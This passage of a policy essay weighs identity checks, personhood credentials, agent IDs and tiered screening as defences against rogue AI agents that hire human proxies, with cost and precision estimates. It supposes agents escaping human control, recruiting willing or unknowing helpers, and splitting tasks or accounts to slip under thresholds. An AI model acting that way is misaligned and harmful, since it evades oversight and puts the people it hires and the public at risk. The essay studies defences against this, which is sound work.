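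The department could probably revive the proposed identity checks more easily than the AI reports. The reports depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025 (White House, 2025). The identity checks depend mainly on an older order, which he signed the day before he left office in 2021. A March notice in the Federal Register (2026) still listed that order among the measures against foreign cyberattacks. The export rule of November 2026 already makes some suppliers ask who uses advanced chips abroad, but it does not require every small host to identify its foreign customers.

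### Checking only the largest users

Another approach is to identify only customers who rent enormous amounts of computing power. The 2023 proposal for a know-your-customer scheme for compute providers focused on developers of the most advanced systems, and more ambitious plans have followed. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs worldwide. Their plan includes identity checks on buyers of computing power, chip registries and limits built into the hardware.

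They mention two possible thresholds. One is a training run of 10²⁵ calculations in total, and the other is a cluster of chips that can perform 10²⁰ calculations per second. A rough example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose an AI chip can perform 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. With 10,000 chips, the run takes:

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

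Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million. A customer with 100 chips would need almost eight years to reach the same total. The second threshold would take even more hardware, 100,000 of these chips, and few customers could afford to reach either threshold.

The Department of Commerce, by contrast, assumed that between 20 and 1,837 providers would each open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that were subject to the rule. That gives a total of 2,000 to 1.8 million accounts a year. The lower figure is hard to believe because the core group included the world's largest cloud companies. The table compares the approaches, with a guess in the last row because there seems to be no published count.

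| Check | Who would have to identify themselves | Rough number of customers | Would it cover one server rented for an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks in the 2024 rule | All foreign customers, plus Americans to the extent needed to show that they are not foreign | 2,000 to 1.8 million new foreign accounts a year, plus American ones | Yes, but lightly if the customer is American |
| AI reports in the 2024 rule | Foreign customers who train certain large models | Unknown, because it depends on technical conditions the department had yet to set | No |
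| A threshold of 10²⁵ calculations | Anyone who trains a model of that size | Probably dozens or hundreds | No |

Checking only customers who rent computing power above a set threshold is better for civil liberties than checking everyone. The threshold would mostly affect companies with lawyers, and would not affect an anonymous blogger or a student. But it would do almost nothing about AI proxies, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A rogue agent might need only a few chips, which a proxy could rent while staying far below the threshold.

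The burden could also grow over time. Better methods allow developers to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold. If the panel lowered it a thousandfold, the training run in the example would cost about $14,000, and the many universities and small companies that could afford it would face checks designed for a few very large companies.

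### Identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies can check their customers' identities without a government rule requiring it. Anthropic introduced limited identity checks for its Claude models in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Anthropic says on its help page *Identity verification on Claude* that the purpose is to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law.

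According to the page, users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine "integrity checks" and other safety and compliance measures. This wording is vague enough to cover almost anyone. In The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, company spokesperson Thariq Shihipar described the requirement much more narrowly. He said it applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged for possible violations but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Both descriptions may be accurate if the company has left itself room to check more people later. Even a small subset can be a lot of people, since Claude has tens of millions of monthly users and one in a thousand of 20 million would be 20,000.

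Anthropic's identity check requires an original government document with a photo, such as a passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and may also require a live selfie. Anthropic refuses scans, photocopies, student cards, temporary paper documents and digital IDs. These restrictions are sensible in that a scan is easier to forge than a card, but a driver waiting for a new licence may have only a temporary paper one, and a person who carries their licence on a phone may have no card to show. Refusing digital IDs also rules out credentials that could confirm a user's age or identity without revealing everything printed on a passport.

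A San Francisco company called Persona collects and stores the documents and selfies. Anthropic can look at them through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images or use them to train its models. It also says it uses the data only to confirm who people are. But according to the same page, Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention, which is not quite consistent with that promise. Persona must delete the data within limits set by Anthropic, but the page doesn't give these in days or years, so users cannot tell how long their passport photos will be kept.

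Someone who fails the check can try again with better lighting or another document, and can then contact Anthropic through a form. Users whose accounts have been banned can appeal through another form, but can reach it only while logged in to the banned account. The page lists possible reasons for a ban after verification, including repeated policy violations, being under 18 and creating an account from an unsupported location. This is more information than many banks give in account-closure letters, but the list is general, and users have no guarantee of learning which reason applied to them.

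The checks became controversial in June, when Anthropic published a new privacy policy due to take effect on July 8. The policy mentions "facial geometry templates", the measurements that face-matching software compares. Biometric Update points out that the policy doesn't specify when the company may ask for them, and cites a Reddit thread's AI-generated summary, which described the community as overwhelmingly opposed. The summary is weak evidence of what Claude's users in general think, because the people in the thread chose to join it.

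Some critics objected to Persona because Founders Fund, the venture firm led by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, had answered a similar complaint by saying that Thiel was not on its board and had no part in its operations. The shared investor is weak evidence of how Persona handles users' data. The Next Web reports a more relevant security incident, in which roughly 2,500 files connected with Persona were accessible on a system authorised for US government use, though it is unclear how sensitive the files were.

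Anthropic has some legal reason to be careful with users' facial data. In Illinois, a company that collects facial geometry without proper consent can owe between $1,000 and $5,000 per violation, so doing this to 10,000 people there could cost at least $10 million. Users elsewhere may have much weaker protection.

A year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify themselves before using some of its most advanced models through its API. Someone from the organisation had to show a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This check depended on which model a customer wanted to use, whereas the one Shihipar described depends on suspicion. OpenAI's approach is more predictable and does not imply that the customer has done anything wrong, but it collects documents from many more honest people.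 The 90-day limit helps against AI proxies because one willing person could verify only about four organisations a year, but it would also inconvenience a consultant who sets up accounts for several clients.

### Foreign access and the June 2026 order

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to disable its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Biometric Update describes the order as an export-control directive that cited national security. Neither Biometric Update nor The Next Web says that American customers could keep using the models. Both published their articles during the dispute, and Biometric Update mentions reports that the White House was working with Anthropic to restore the models.

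The episode suggests an argument for identity checks unrelated to catching criminals. Export controls normally restrict foreign access, so a company that cannot tell which customers are foreign may have to cut everyone off to comply with such an order. A company that had already checked customers' documents could perhaps keep serving those at home. But the same records would make it easy to exclude people by nationality, and a government that knew they existed might order exclusions more often. Shihipar said the new verification policy had no connection to the rollout of these models. The Next Web was sceptical because of the timing, but offered no direct evidence of one.

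### Discord's identity images

Storing identity documents puts the people who submit them at risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on a customer-service contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. An adult whom Discord had wrongly judged to be a child had to submit an ID to correct the mistake, and so risked having it exposed.

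Anthropic's flagged users are in a similar position. If Shihipar's description is right, users who are not flagged never give Persona anything, while someone flagged by mistake must choose between submitting a passport and possibly losing an account. Checking only flagged users greatly reduces the number of documents a thief could steal, but the remaining risk falls partly on people who did nothing wrong. The Discord case shows that a service's own security may not help if an outside company holds the images, though it involved a different contractor and does not show that Persona would suffer a similar leak.

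Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then dropped it after users objected to sharing their IDs with a firm linked to Peter Thiel. Those users had some influence over Discord because they could move their conversations to another service. Cloud customers would have had less influence under the Commerce Department's rule, because a provider could have replaced an unpopular vendor but could not have stopped checking identities unless the department granted it an exemption.

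## Designs that exclude fewer people

In most of the checks described so far, a service first asks a person for something, such as a passport, a selfie or an explanation of a payment. Services could exclude fewer people if they made AI agents identify themselves, asked customers to prove only that they are human, saved demanding checks for risky requests, or gave people a quick way to correct mistakes. A person who willingly acts for an agent could still get past most of these designs.

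### Making the agent identify itself

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID would carry details such as the company running it, the system's safety certificates and any earlier incidents. When an agent contacts a hotel's booking service, for example, the service would check a digital signature to confirm that the company issued the ID. If an agent started other agents, their IDs could link back to its own, which would help an investigator connect tasks that look unrelated.

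The ID would usually not name the user. Chan and colleagues think naming the user is appropriate only when the stakes are high, for instance when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure. They would have payment services slow down agents without an ID but still let them in. Agents with an ID might be allowed to skip CAPTCHA puzzles.

Having AI agents carry identifiers avoids nearly all the harms of an identity check for people who don't use agents. They need no document, no software compares their faces, and the service stores no copy of their passport that could be stolen. But a rogue agent has no reason to carry an identifier, and someone who runs a model on a rented server can leave it out.

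In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues point out that a service would have trouble requiring agent IDs if it also deals with ordinary software, which has none. They suggest a separate "agent channel" with faster access and fewer limits, so that agents have a reason to use it. The service could close this channel during an emergency without cutting off its human customers.

Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

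In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want to make identification compulsory. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a new kind of company that humans own and AI agents run. A registry would record each A-corp's owner and a public key. The agent in charge would hold the matching private key, a secret code for signing the A-corp's actions, and could give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. A shop receiving an order could check the signature against the registry in a fraction of a second.

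The shop would not normally learn who owns the A-corp, just as it does not need to know who is behind a valid credit card number, but investigators could find the owner if something went wrong. The proposal is not entirely consistent about this, because it also describes A-corps as tying AI actions "publicly" to known humans.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle never chose to deal with the agent, and a deceptive agent can lie about who it is. Some businesses prefer not to identify their customers, either because the trade is illegal or to avoid the cost. The law should therefore eventually require agents to register and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm, and legitimate financial firms might have to exclude unregistered agents. People acting for themselves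 would face no new checks.

That promise would be hard to keep. A shop that is liable for serving an unregistered agent has to know which customers are agents. Many agents can use a website much as a person does, so the safest course is to make everyone prove they are human. The US cloud rule had the same problem, since a provider had to question Americans to find the foreigners. Lawmakers could limit liability to businesses that ignored clear signs of an agent, but the rule would then catch fewer agents.

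A willing proxy could also register an A-corp for an agent and collect a fee. The registry would then show a real person who knows almost nothing about what the agent does. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so this owner would usually risk only the money in the company, although courts could reach the owner's personal assets if there was fraud or the company had too little capital. A person who posts a job or rents a server in their own name for an agent would avoid the system, because no agent appears in the transaction.

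In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) object to governing software through incentives and penalties designed for people. They would rely more on training and on APIs, which limit what an agent can do by accepting only certain commands. This doesn't burden ordinary users, but the limits depend on the company that runs the API. For example, RentAHuman's API let anyone with a valid key post listings for bulk accounts.

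"Know your agent" checks apply a similar idea to payments. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues that markets need a way to establish who authorised an agent's action and what limits they set, and to reconstruct the action afterwards. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a digital mandate for the agent's payments. If a user signed a mandate for $60 of groceries, a shop could reject the agent's order for a $600 phone. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes another protocol, KYAPay, which combines verified identity claims and payment details in one token so that an agent can sign up for a new service and pay in a single step.

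These checks protect users from their own agents' mistakes and also help businesses. However, a token based on verified identity still excludes people who lack accepted documents. Among them, a blind customer who relies on an agent to shop would lose more than someone who can use the website directly.

An agent without an identifier also has other ways to transact. Gong notes that banks check customers' identities before opening an account, while software-controlled wallets can already transact without a bank account through decentralised finance, a set of trading and lending services that run on blockchains. Alternatively, the agent could hire a person who has a bank account.

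None of this is a working system yet. Companies have released protocols that let agents communicate and pay, but Gong does not consider them a coherent financial architecture. IDs for individual instances are only proposed, and the A-corp registry does not exist, although it would use much the same technology as the certificates that secure websites.

### Proving only that someone is human

A personhood credential lets people prove that they are human without saying who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) relies on AI systems being unable to appear convincingly as a person in the physical world or to break modern cryptography.

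Suppose a woman applies at a government office that issues one credential to each holder of a tax number. The office confirms that she has not received one before and puts the credential on her phone. When she signs up to a freelancing site, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Each site she joins would identify her by a different pseudonym, which stays the same whenever she returns, so the site could detect an attempt to open a second account. Even if the sites and the office compared records, they could not link her activity through the credential. She would have to renew the credential or confirm that she still holds it from time to time, which makes a stolen one less useful.

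With this design, the platform holds no passport or face scan, so a data thief can steal far less from it. The design should also reduce the fear of being watched, although a site could still track users by other means, such as their browser or payment details. A similar credential can prove someone's age. Discord's users could have used one to appeal age decisions without sending images of their IDs to a contractor.

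The design could make some false positives more harmful, though. A courier deactivated by mistake can sometimes open another account today, but a platform that recognises her credential can keep her out permanently. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that stricter enforcement could also hurt users who break a rule by accident, and say users need to be able to find and understand the rules beforehand.

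The choice of issuer matters because a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a private issuer might put its own profits first. In a user study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), some participants wanted a single issuer, and one of them suggested the government. Others preferred several issuers that could flag one another's misuse of data. Having several issuers would give people a choice but weaken the limit of one credential per person, because the limit applies to each issuer separately. If a platform accepts five issuers, one person could open five accounts.

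If issuers rely on government documents, many people who have none will be unable to get a credential, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. Adler and colleagues note that issuers could instead let other people vouch for an applicant, which might help some of those whom a passport check excludes. They also expect fewer people to be excluded if services use credentials only for optional features.

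More recent designs have similar gaps. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes a system that appears to build on the European Union's digital identity wallets. The system excludes residents of countries outside it and anyone without a personal device that can run the wallet. A state that revokes a person's wallet identity also stops their supply of new tokens, a power that no platform has. *ShadowPath* (2026), which proposes a more private way to check whether a credential is still valid, warns that people with weak devices, poor connections or accessibility needs may face delays or exclusion.

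The more serious limitation for AI proxies is that a willing proxy holds a valid credential. A person can sign up to a service and then hand the account to an agent. Adler and colleagues concede that the service might struggle to notice this without signs such as activity at all hours. An unknowing proxy, such as Krook's fertiliser buyer, would also hold a valid credential.

But the credential does limit how many accounts an agent can obtain. Under the design in *Clear Human Web*, each person gets a fixed number of identities per site in each period, so renting one out uses up part of the owner's allowance. Suppose the limit is one, and an agent pays $150 per account, the price offered in one RentAHuman listing. A thousand accounts would cost $150,000 and require a thousand willing people, some of whom might reveal the scheme, while a single account would still cost $150. Personhood credentials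 therefore protect fairly well against an agent that needs many accounts, such as one posting fake reviews, but poorly against one that needs a single bank account.

Anonymity also makes investigation harder, because a personhood credential on its own gives the police only a pseudonym, whereas an ordinary identity check gives them the proxy's name. Adler and colleagues accept that some services will need to know who is behind an agent. A bank would need to know this anyway to comply with anti-money-laundering rules, so the credential is more suitable for forums, review sites and customers who post small jobs.

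Nobody has shown that credentials meeting Adler and colleagues' requirements work at scale, though related systems have millions of users. The largest, Worldcoin, announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, while its rival Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022. Some governments restricted Worldcoin's data collection, saying it broke local law, though some later lifted the restrictions. The Canadian province of British Columbia issues a similar credential.

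### Heavier checks for bigger risks

A service can also apply stricter checks to riskier requests. A customer who rents a small server might need only a working payment card, while one who orders thousands of chips would have to name the company and its owners. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their scheme that would cover only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

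Light checks let people without documents keep access to small transactions. They also give firms less reason to de-risk, because small customers cost less to check. In the earlier example, a $50 review made a customer who brings in $20 a year unprofitable. A $2 check would leave the firm $18, if the regulator accepted it. But if the firm still risked a large fine whenever a small customer turned out badly, it would have the same reason as before to refuse the whole group.

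Banks have used tiered accounts on a large scale for years. In 2013 Nigeria's central bank introduced three tiers of account, the lowest of which had low limits but was open to people without an identity document. In 2023 it began requiring an identity number or a bank verification number for that tier too. A light tier lasts only as long as the government is willing to keep it. Officials can also lower a limit a long way, as the US Treasury did when it set a $200 threshold for cash reports near the Mexican border.

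People can evade a threshold by splitting a large request into small ones. Suppose a cloud provider lets each person open one account without identification and spend up to a monthly limit. An agent that runs ten AI chips for 30 days at $2 an hour each would spend $14,400, plus the $150 it pays proxies for each account.

| Monthly limit without identification | Accounts the agent needs | Cost of the accounts |
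|---|---|---|
| $100 | 144 | $21,600 |
| $500 | 29 | $4,350 |
| $2,000 | 8 | $1,200 |

A $100 limit would more than double the agent's costs in the first month, but it would also make a student with a $120 project show her passport. A $2,000 limit would spare the student and barely slow the agent. The example also assumes that the provider can restrict each person to one account, which it could not do without an identity check or personhood credential.

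The agent could spread its accounts across several providers so that none of them saw the total. The providers could detect this by pooling their customer records, but that would undo much of the privacy that a light tier offers. Searching for splitting also catches innocent people, such as a restaurant owner who happens to deposit $9,500 in cash every Monday.

Price is a poor guide to danger. Most of the abusive jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman cost less than $25, so a screen limited to expensive jobs would have missed them. A platform could instead sort jobs by type, with light checks for deliveries and heavier ones for opening financial accounts or buying dangerous chemicals. This would stop the most obvious requests, but an agent could still split a plot into errands that each get only light checks.

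### Notice, reasons and appeal

All these designs would still refuse some people by mistake. Procedural rights require a firm to find and correct such mistakes quickly. If a courier failed a selfie check, the platform would tell her at once that her photos did not match. She could then send a better photo to someone who could restore her account and would have to answer by a fixed date. The deadline matters a great deal to someone on a low income. For the Texas workers whose pay Human Rights Watch calculated, a suspension of three working days would cost about $120, compared with about $410 for two weeks.

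The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive contains rights of this kind. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put these rules into national law, so it is too early to know how well they work.

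The directive would have helped many of the Californian drivers who said they received no reason for their deactivation. It would do less for a worker whose reviewer sees only the two photos the software has already compared, or for one who cannot pay the rent while waiting two weeks for a reply. It also protects only workers, so a customer would have to rely on other law or on the platform's goodwill if the platform blocked a harmless job.

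The right to a basic payment account goes further, because it obliges a bank to accept customers it might prefer to refuse. The EU's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives this right to anyone legally resident in the Union, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address. The account must allow cash withdrawals, transfers and card payments, but the bank need not offer credit. The bank must open the account or refuse it within ten business days of receiving a complete application.

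This largely prevents de-risking of individuals, because a bank cannot refuse a poor customer merely for being unprofitable. Identity checks still apply, and a bank must still refuse an account that would break anti-money-laundering law. The bank must generally give the specific reason for a refusal in writing, unless the law forbids disclosure, as it does with reports of suspicious activity.

Member states have had to apply the right since 2016, so this design has been used at scale. The Finnish figures show that banks refused individuals, who have a right to basic services, far less often than companies and other organisations, which have no such right. The right is probably part of the reason, but a company's owners and payments are also harder to check. Comparing refusal rates for individuals before and after the right took effect would be better evidence.

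Other evidence is less encouraging. Some banks in Finland demanded a Finnish identity code from foreigners who wanted basic services until the country's supervisor stepped in, which suggests that the right to a basic account works much better when a supervisor enforces it. Cost can also be an obstacle. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Deutsche Bank's fee of €8.99 a month for a basic account was too high. The right seems to help most ordinary customers, but it has been less reliable for migrants and poor people, who need it most.

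It would also not have helped the Somali money-transfer firms or most charities, because it covers consumers, not organisations. Extending it to them would be harder to justify, since a bank that had to serve a transfer firm would also take on the risk of everyone who sends money through that firm. Requiring banks to give such firms specific reasons and a chance to answer them would be a more modest step.

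A right to an account also protects some AI proxies. A bank could not refuse a person with valid documents just because it vaguely suspected that someone else might use the account. It could still monitor payments, and the directive lets it close an account that the customer deliberately uses for illegal purposes. A customer who doesn't know they are a proxy isn't doing this deliberately, so the bank would need to explain the problem before expecting them to stop.

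Giving reasons for a block can help an unknowing proxy. A worker who learns that a platform blocked a job because it involved opening a bank account for a stranger will probably be more careful next time. But a knowing proxy would learn from the same message which wording to avoid, so platforms have some reason to explain what was wrong with the job without revealing exactly how they detected it.

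## Comparing the cases and weighing the costs against the threat

The table compares the five cases. Most designers of these checks had human wrongdoing in mind, so what the checks caught is only indirect evidence about AI proxies.

| Case | What someone checked | Who bore the cost | What the check caught | Could people appeal? | How well anyone has measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening jobs on RentAHuman | The text of 303 listings | Nobody yet, as the site did not use the rules; in practice, customers with unusual errands and their workers | 52 listings, of which the researchers counted 51 as abuse | Not tested | Exact counts, but disputable labels |
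| Banks dropping money-transfer firms and charities | Whether the bank could tell who was behind a customer's payments | Migrants' families, small firms, people who depend on aid | Unknown for the closures themselves | Rarely, and mainly through the courts | Closures fairly well, harm to families poorly |
| Banks closing particular accounts | Payments, and sometimes reputation | Cash businesses, gun shops, Muslim charities, some political customers | Unknown, partly because suspicion reports are secret | Weakly, since many customers never learn the reason | Poorly |
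| Identity checks on gig and remote workers | Documents, selfies, the right to work | Workers whom the software rejects or whose papers are unusual | Some rented accounts and stolen identities, but no full counts | Usually, though workers and companies disagree about how well it works | Software errors well, wrongful removals poorly |
| Identity checks on cloud and AI customers | Documents, company owners, payment details | Foreign customers, small hosts and anonymous users under the 2024 rule; flagged users at Anthropic | Nothing under the 2024 rule, which seems never to have taken effect; no figures from AI companies | Planned in the rule; by form at Anthropic | Hardly at all, apart from cost estimates |

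Only the RentAHuman study counted both hits and mistakes, and only for rules that nobody was using. Such counts are hard to get in the other cases. A bank that drops a money-transfer firm never learns what the firm would have done with the account, so wrongful and wise refusals look the same in its records. A company could learn more by accepting a small random sample of the customers it would normally refuse and watching them closely, but few banks would volunteer for this while one bad customer can bring a large fine.

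Appeals seem to work best when the dispute is about who someone is. A courier whose selfie fails can send a better photo, but a customer whom a bank suspects of acting for somebody else has to prove that they aren't, often without knowing what caused the suspicion. Checks for AI proxies would mostly lead to disputes about who is behind a customer, so a right of appeal would help those customers less than it helps couriers.

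### How AI proxies differ from money launderers

Much of the evidence about exclusion comes from anti-money-laundering rules, but differences between launderers and AI proxies affect how far it applies. Most obviously, laundering is a large and permanent business, while no published incident shows a misaligned agent hiring anyone. A bank that looks for launderers will find some, but a platform that looks for people working for rogue agents might search for years and find only false positives, which is a strong argument against broad checks.

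The severity of the possible harm is an argument for checks aimed at AI proxies. One more laundered payment usually makes an existing problem slightly worse, so a country can survive missing most of them. An AI agent that obtained a dangerous pathogen through a hired courier could do far more damage, and a check that stopped it might justify years of false alarms.

Identity checks should also work better against software than against launderers, who have faces and passports. If the test results of early 2025 still hold, an agent needs a person to pass the check, and that person might refuse or tell someone. But this advantage disappears once somebody agrees to help.

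Deterrence is a weaker defence of checks on AI proxies than of anti-money-laundering rules, because penalties would probably deter fewer people. A launderer may fear prison, but an AI agent cannot be imprisoned, so penalties can deter only the people involved with it. A long sentence might deter a proxy who knows what he is doing, but it would not deter a worker who thinks he is buying fertiliser for a gardener.

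Launderers also have to move a lot of money, but an agent might need only a few $10 errands and a small server. No reporting threshold would catch payments that small unless it covered nearly everyone. Rules copied from banking would therefore either miss most AI proxies or burden far more people than the banking rules do now.

Finally, AI companies can monitor an agent directly, while no one has a comparable record of a launderer's plans. This monitoring burdens fewer uninvolved people than checking proxies does, and it can reveal what an errand is for. But it cannot cover models that people run privately on rented servers, so the case for checking proxies depends mainly on how dangerous those models are.

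### Ten threats in a million tasks

Suppose a platform screens 1,000,000 tasks, 10 of which are real threats. The screen catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other tasks. These numbers are illustrative, although Mehta and Deshkumar's rules did flag 0.4% of the listings they considered harmless. The true rate is probably higher.

threats flagged = 10 × 0.9 = 9

harmless tasks flagged = 999,990 × 0.004 = about 4,000

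precision = 9 / (9 + 4,000) = about 0.2%

A moderator would have to review about 445 flagged tasks for every real threat. The next table uses the same screen and changes only the number of threats.

| Real threats per million tasks | Threats flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 4,000 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 90 | 4,000 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 3,996 | 18% |
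| 10,000 | 9,000 | 3,960 | 69% |
| 300,000 | 270,000 | 2,800 | 99% |

The last row is realistic for ordinary abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research finding that about 30% of jobs on the site Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts in bulk or solving CAPTCHAs. The same screen could therefore work very well against common fraud but be nearly useless against rogue agents.

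The base rate also depends on what a platform counts as a threat. In YeckehZaare's sample, about 9% of listings had an agent or bot label, or about 92,000 per million. But an agent that pays someone to collect a parcel is not a threat. A platform that counted every agent as a threat could report very high precision even if most of the errands it blocked were harmless.

Better software would help, but it would have to raise far fewer false alarms. If 10 in a million tasks were threats, the screen could wrongly flag only about 9 harmless tasks, instead of 4,000, for half its flags to be right.

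Low precision can be acceptable if someone reviews the flags before the platform acts on them. If each review takes 15 minutes, the 4,009 flags need about 1,000 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person. At $40 an hour, this costs about $40,000, or $4,500 per threat found. That would be cheap if the reviewer recognised the threats, but an unknowing proxy's errand may look harmless to a person too. If the platform deactivated accounts without a review, up to 4,000 honest customers could lose theirs.

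Airlines, for example, send booking data for flights to and from the European Union to national authorities, whose software compares it with databases and with profiles of suspicious travel. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022), the EU's highest court, noted that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people flagged this way were false matches when someone reviewed them individually. The Court still considered the system suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime because it had identified some passengers who posed a risk. But it said the system's suitability depended essentially on staff checking the results properly.

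In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula are less confident. They point out that the Court never said how many false positives would be too many, and did not address the base-rate problem although it came up at the hearing. They also doubt that officials can think carefully about thousands of false matches, because reviewers tend to trust a computer's output, especially when it agrees with their prejudices.

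These doubts apply even more to gig work, because a moderator looking at an order for fertiliser has no list of tasks set by rogue AI agents to compare it with, whereas an official checking a match with a police database can compare names and dates of birth.

### How likely a disaster would have to be

Whether a check is worth having depends partly on how much harm the threat could do, which precision does not measure. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) judge a security measure by four quantities: the loss from a successful attack, its likelihood, the share of the risk that the measure removes, and the measure's cost. When the likelihood is unknown, analysts can calculate how high it would have to be for the measure to pay for itself. Slate describes this "break-even analysis" and applies it to the growth in US homeland security spending.

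Let *C* be the yearly cost of a check, *L* the loss from a disaster and *r* the share of the risk that the check removes. The check pays if:

yearly probability of disaster > *C* / (*L* × *r*)

As an illustration, suppose the check costs $1 billion a year, a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and the check removes 1% of the risk.

$1 billion / ($1 trillion × 0.01) = 10%

The check is worth its cost only if the chance of a disaster is above 10% a year. At that rate, a disaster would be slightly more likely than not within seven years, and anyone who believed this would probably want much stronger measures than an identity check. But the threshold changes a lot with *L* and *r*, as the table shows for a check that still costs $1 billion a year.

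| Loss from a disaster | Check removes 0.1% of the risk | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | never pays | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $10 trillion | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| $100 trillion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.002% |

The largest loss in the table is roughly a year's output of the world economy. Someone who thinks an AI disaster could be that bad, and that a check would remove a tenth of the risk, should support the check even if the yearly probability of such a disaster is only one in 10,000. If they thought the check would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the probability would have to be at least one in 100 to justify it.

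Better evidence about *r* is probably easier to get than better evidence about *L*, because researchers can test how often a check stops an agent. *r* is the share of possible disasters that would depend on a platform, multiplied by the share of those that a check there would stop. If 20% would depend on a gig platform and a check there would stop 5% of those, the check removes 1% of the total risk. An identity check on workers might do worse, since most AI proxies could pass it honestly. A rule against jobs that ask people to open bank accounts for strangers might do better, at least until agents learned to get round it.

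People also tend to overestimate how likely a disaster is when they imagine it vividly. Schneier on Security's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011) reproduces the abstract of a book by Mueller and Stewart, who found that the increase in US homeland security spending exceeded $1 trillion in the decade after the September 11 attacks. They accused officials of concentrating on worst cases and of adding probabilities instead of multiplying them.

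The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an agent escapes human control, a 20% chance that an escaped agent pursues something very harmful, and a 5% chance that it then succeeds on a disastrous scale. Multiplying these guesses gives a 0.1% chance of disaster each year, while adding them gives a meaningless 35%. The $1 billion check would cost far more than it saved if the loss were $1 trillion, but it would break even at $100 trillion.

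The cost *C* should include harm to the people a check excludes, and money is a poor measure of that harm. If the check wrongly suspended 100,000 gig workers for two weeks, and each lost $410 as in the Texas example, the total would be $41 million, which adds only 4% to the cost of a $1 billion programme. But this calculation counts a dollar lost by a driver with no savings the same as a dollar a bank spends on software, and it leaves out lost homes, lost privacy and fear. A check whose estimated benefits barely cover its estimated costs is therefore probably not worth having.

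### Acting before there is evidence

The usual argument for acting early is that some losses are permanent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues against weighing AI's benefits and risks like a drug's benefits and side effects, because "extinction is forever" and would affect everyone. It calls for slower AI development until existential risk is negligible, for instance below 0.001% per century. If one agent with enough human helpers could cause such a loss, acting only after the first confirmed case might be too late.

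*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how the legal scholar John McGinnis uses cost-benefit analysis to argue against regulating AI for existential risks, because he thinks regulation would delay extraordinary benefits. Critics of precautionary AI rules also draw on the work of Cass Sunstein, but his position supports the argument above. Sunstein accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. He adds that regulators should choose the least costly way of achieving their aim, which would favour a narrow check on dangerous jobs over identity checks for every worker.

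Irreversibility is a better argument for controlling dangerous AI systems directly than for checking proxies. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a particle collider that some people feared could cause a catastrophe. It considers keeping the chance of catastrophe far below one in 10¹⁵ a year, but concedes that some forms of cost-benefit analysis might find this too strict. A laboratory can meet any such limit by leaving the collider off. A check on gig workers, however, would leave most of the risk from a rogue agent in place, because the agent could find another route. Even someone who wants to eliminate the risk would therefore get rather little in return for the burden the check imposes.

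Institutions are also slow. The US cloud rule was apparently still unfinished almost three years after it was proposed, while an agent that can copy itself might spread within days. Governments could prepare checks now and switch them on only when there is evidence of a threat. This would spare people the burden until then, but it works only if somebody notices the threat.

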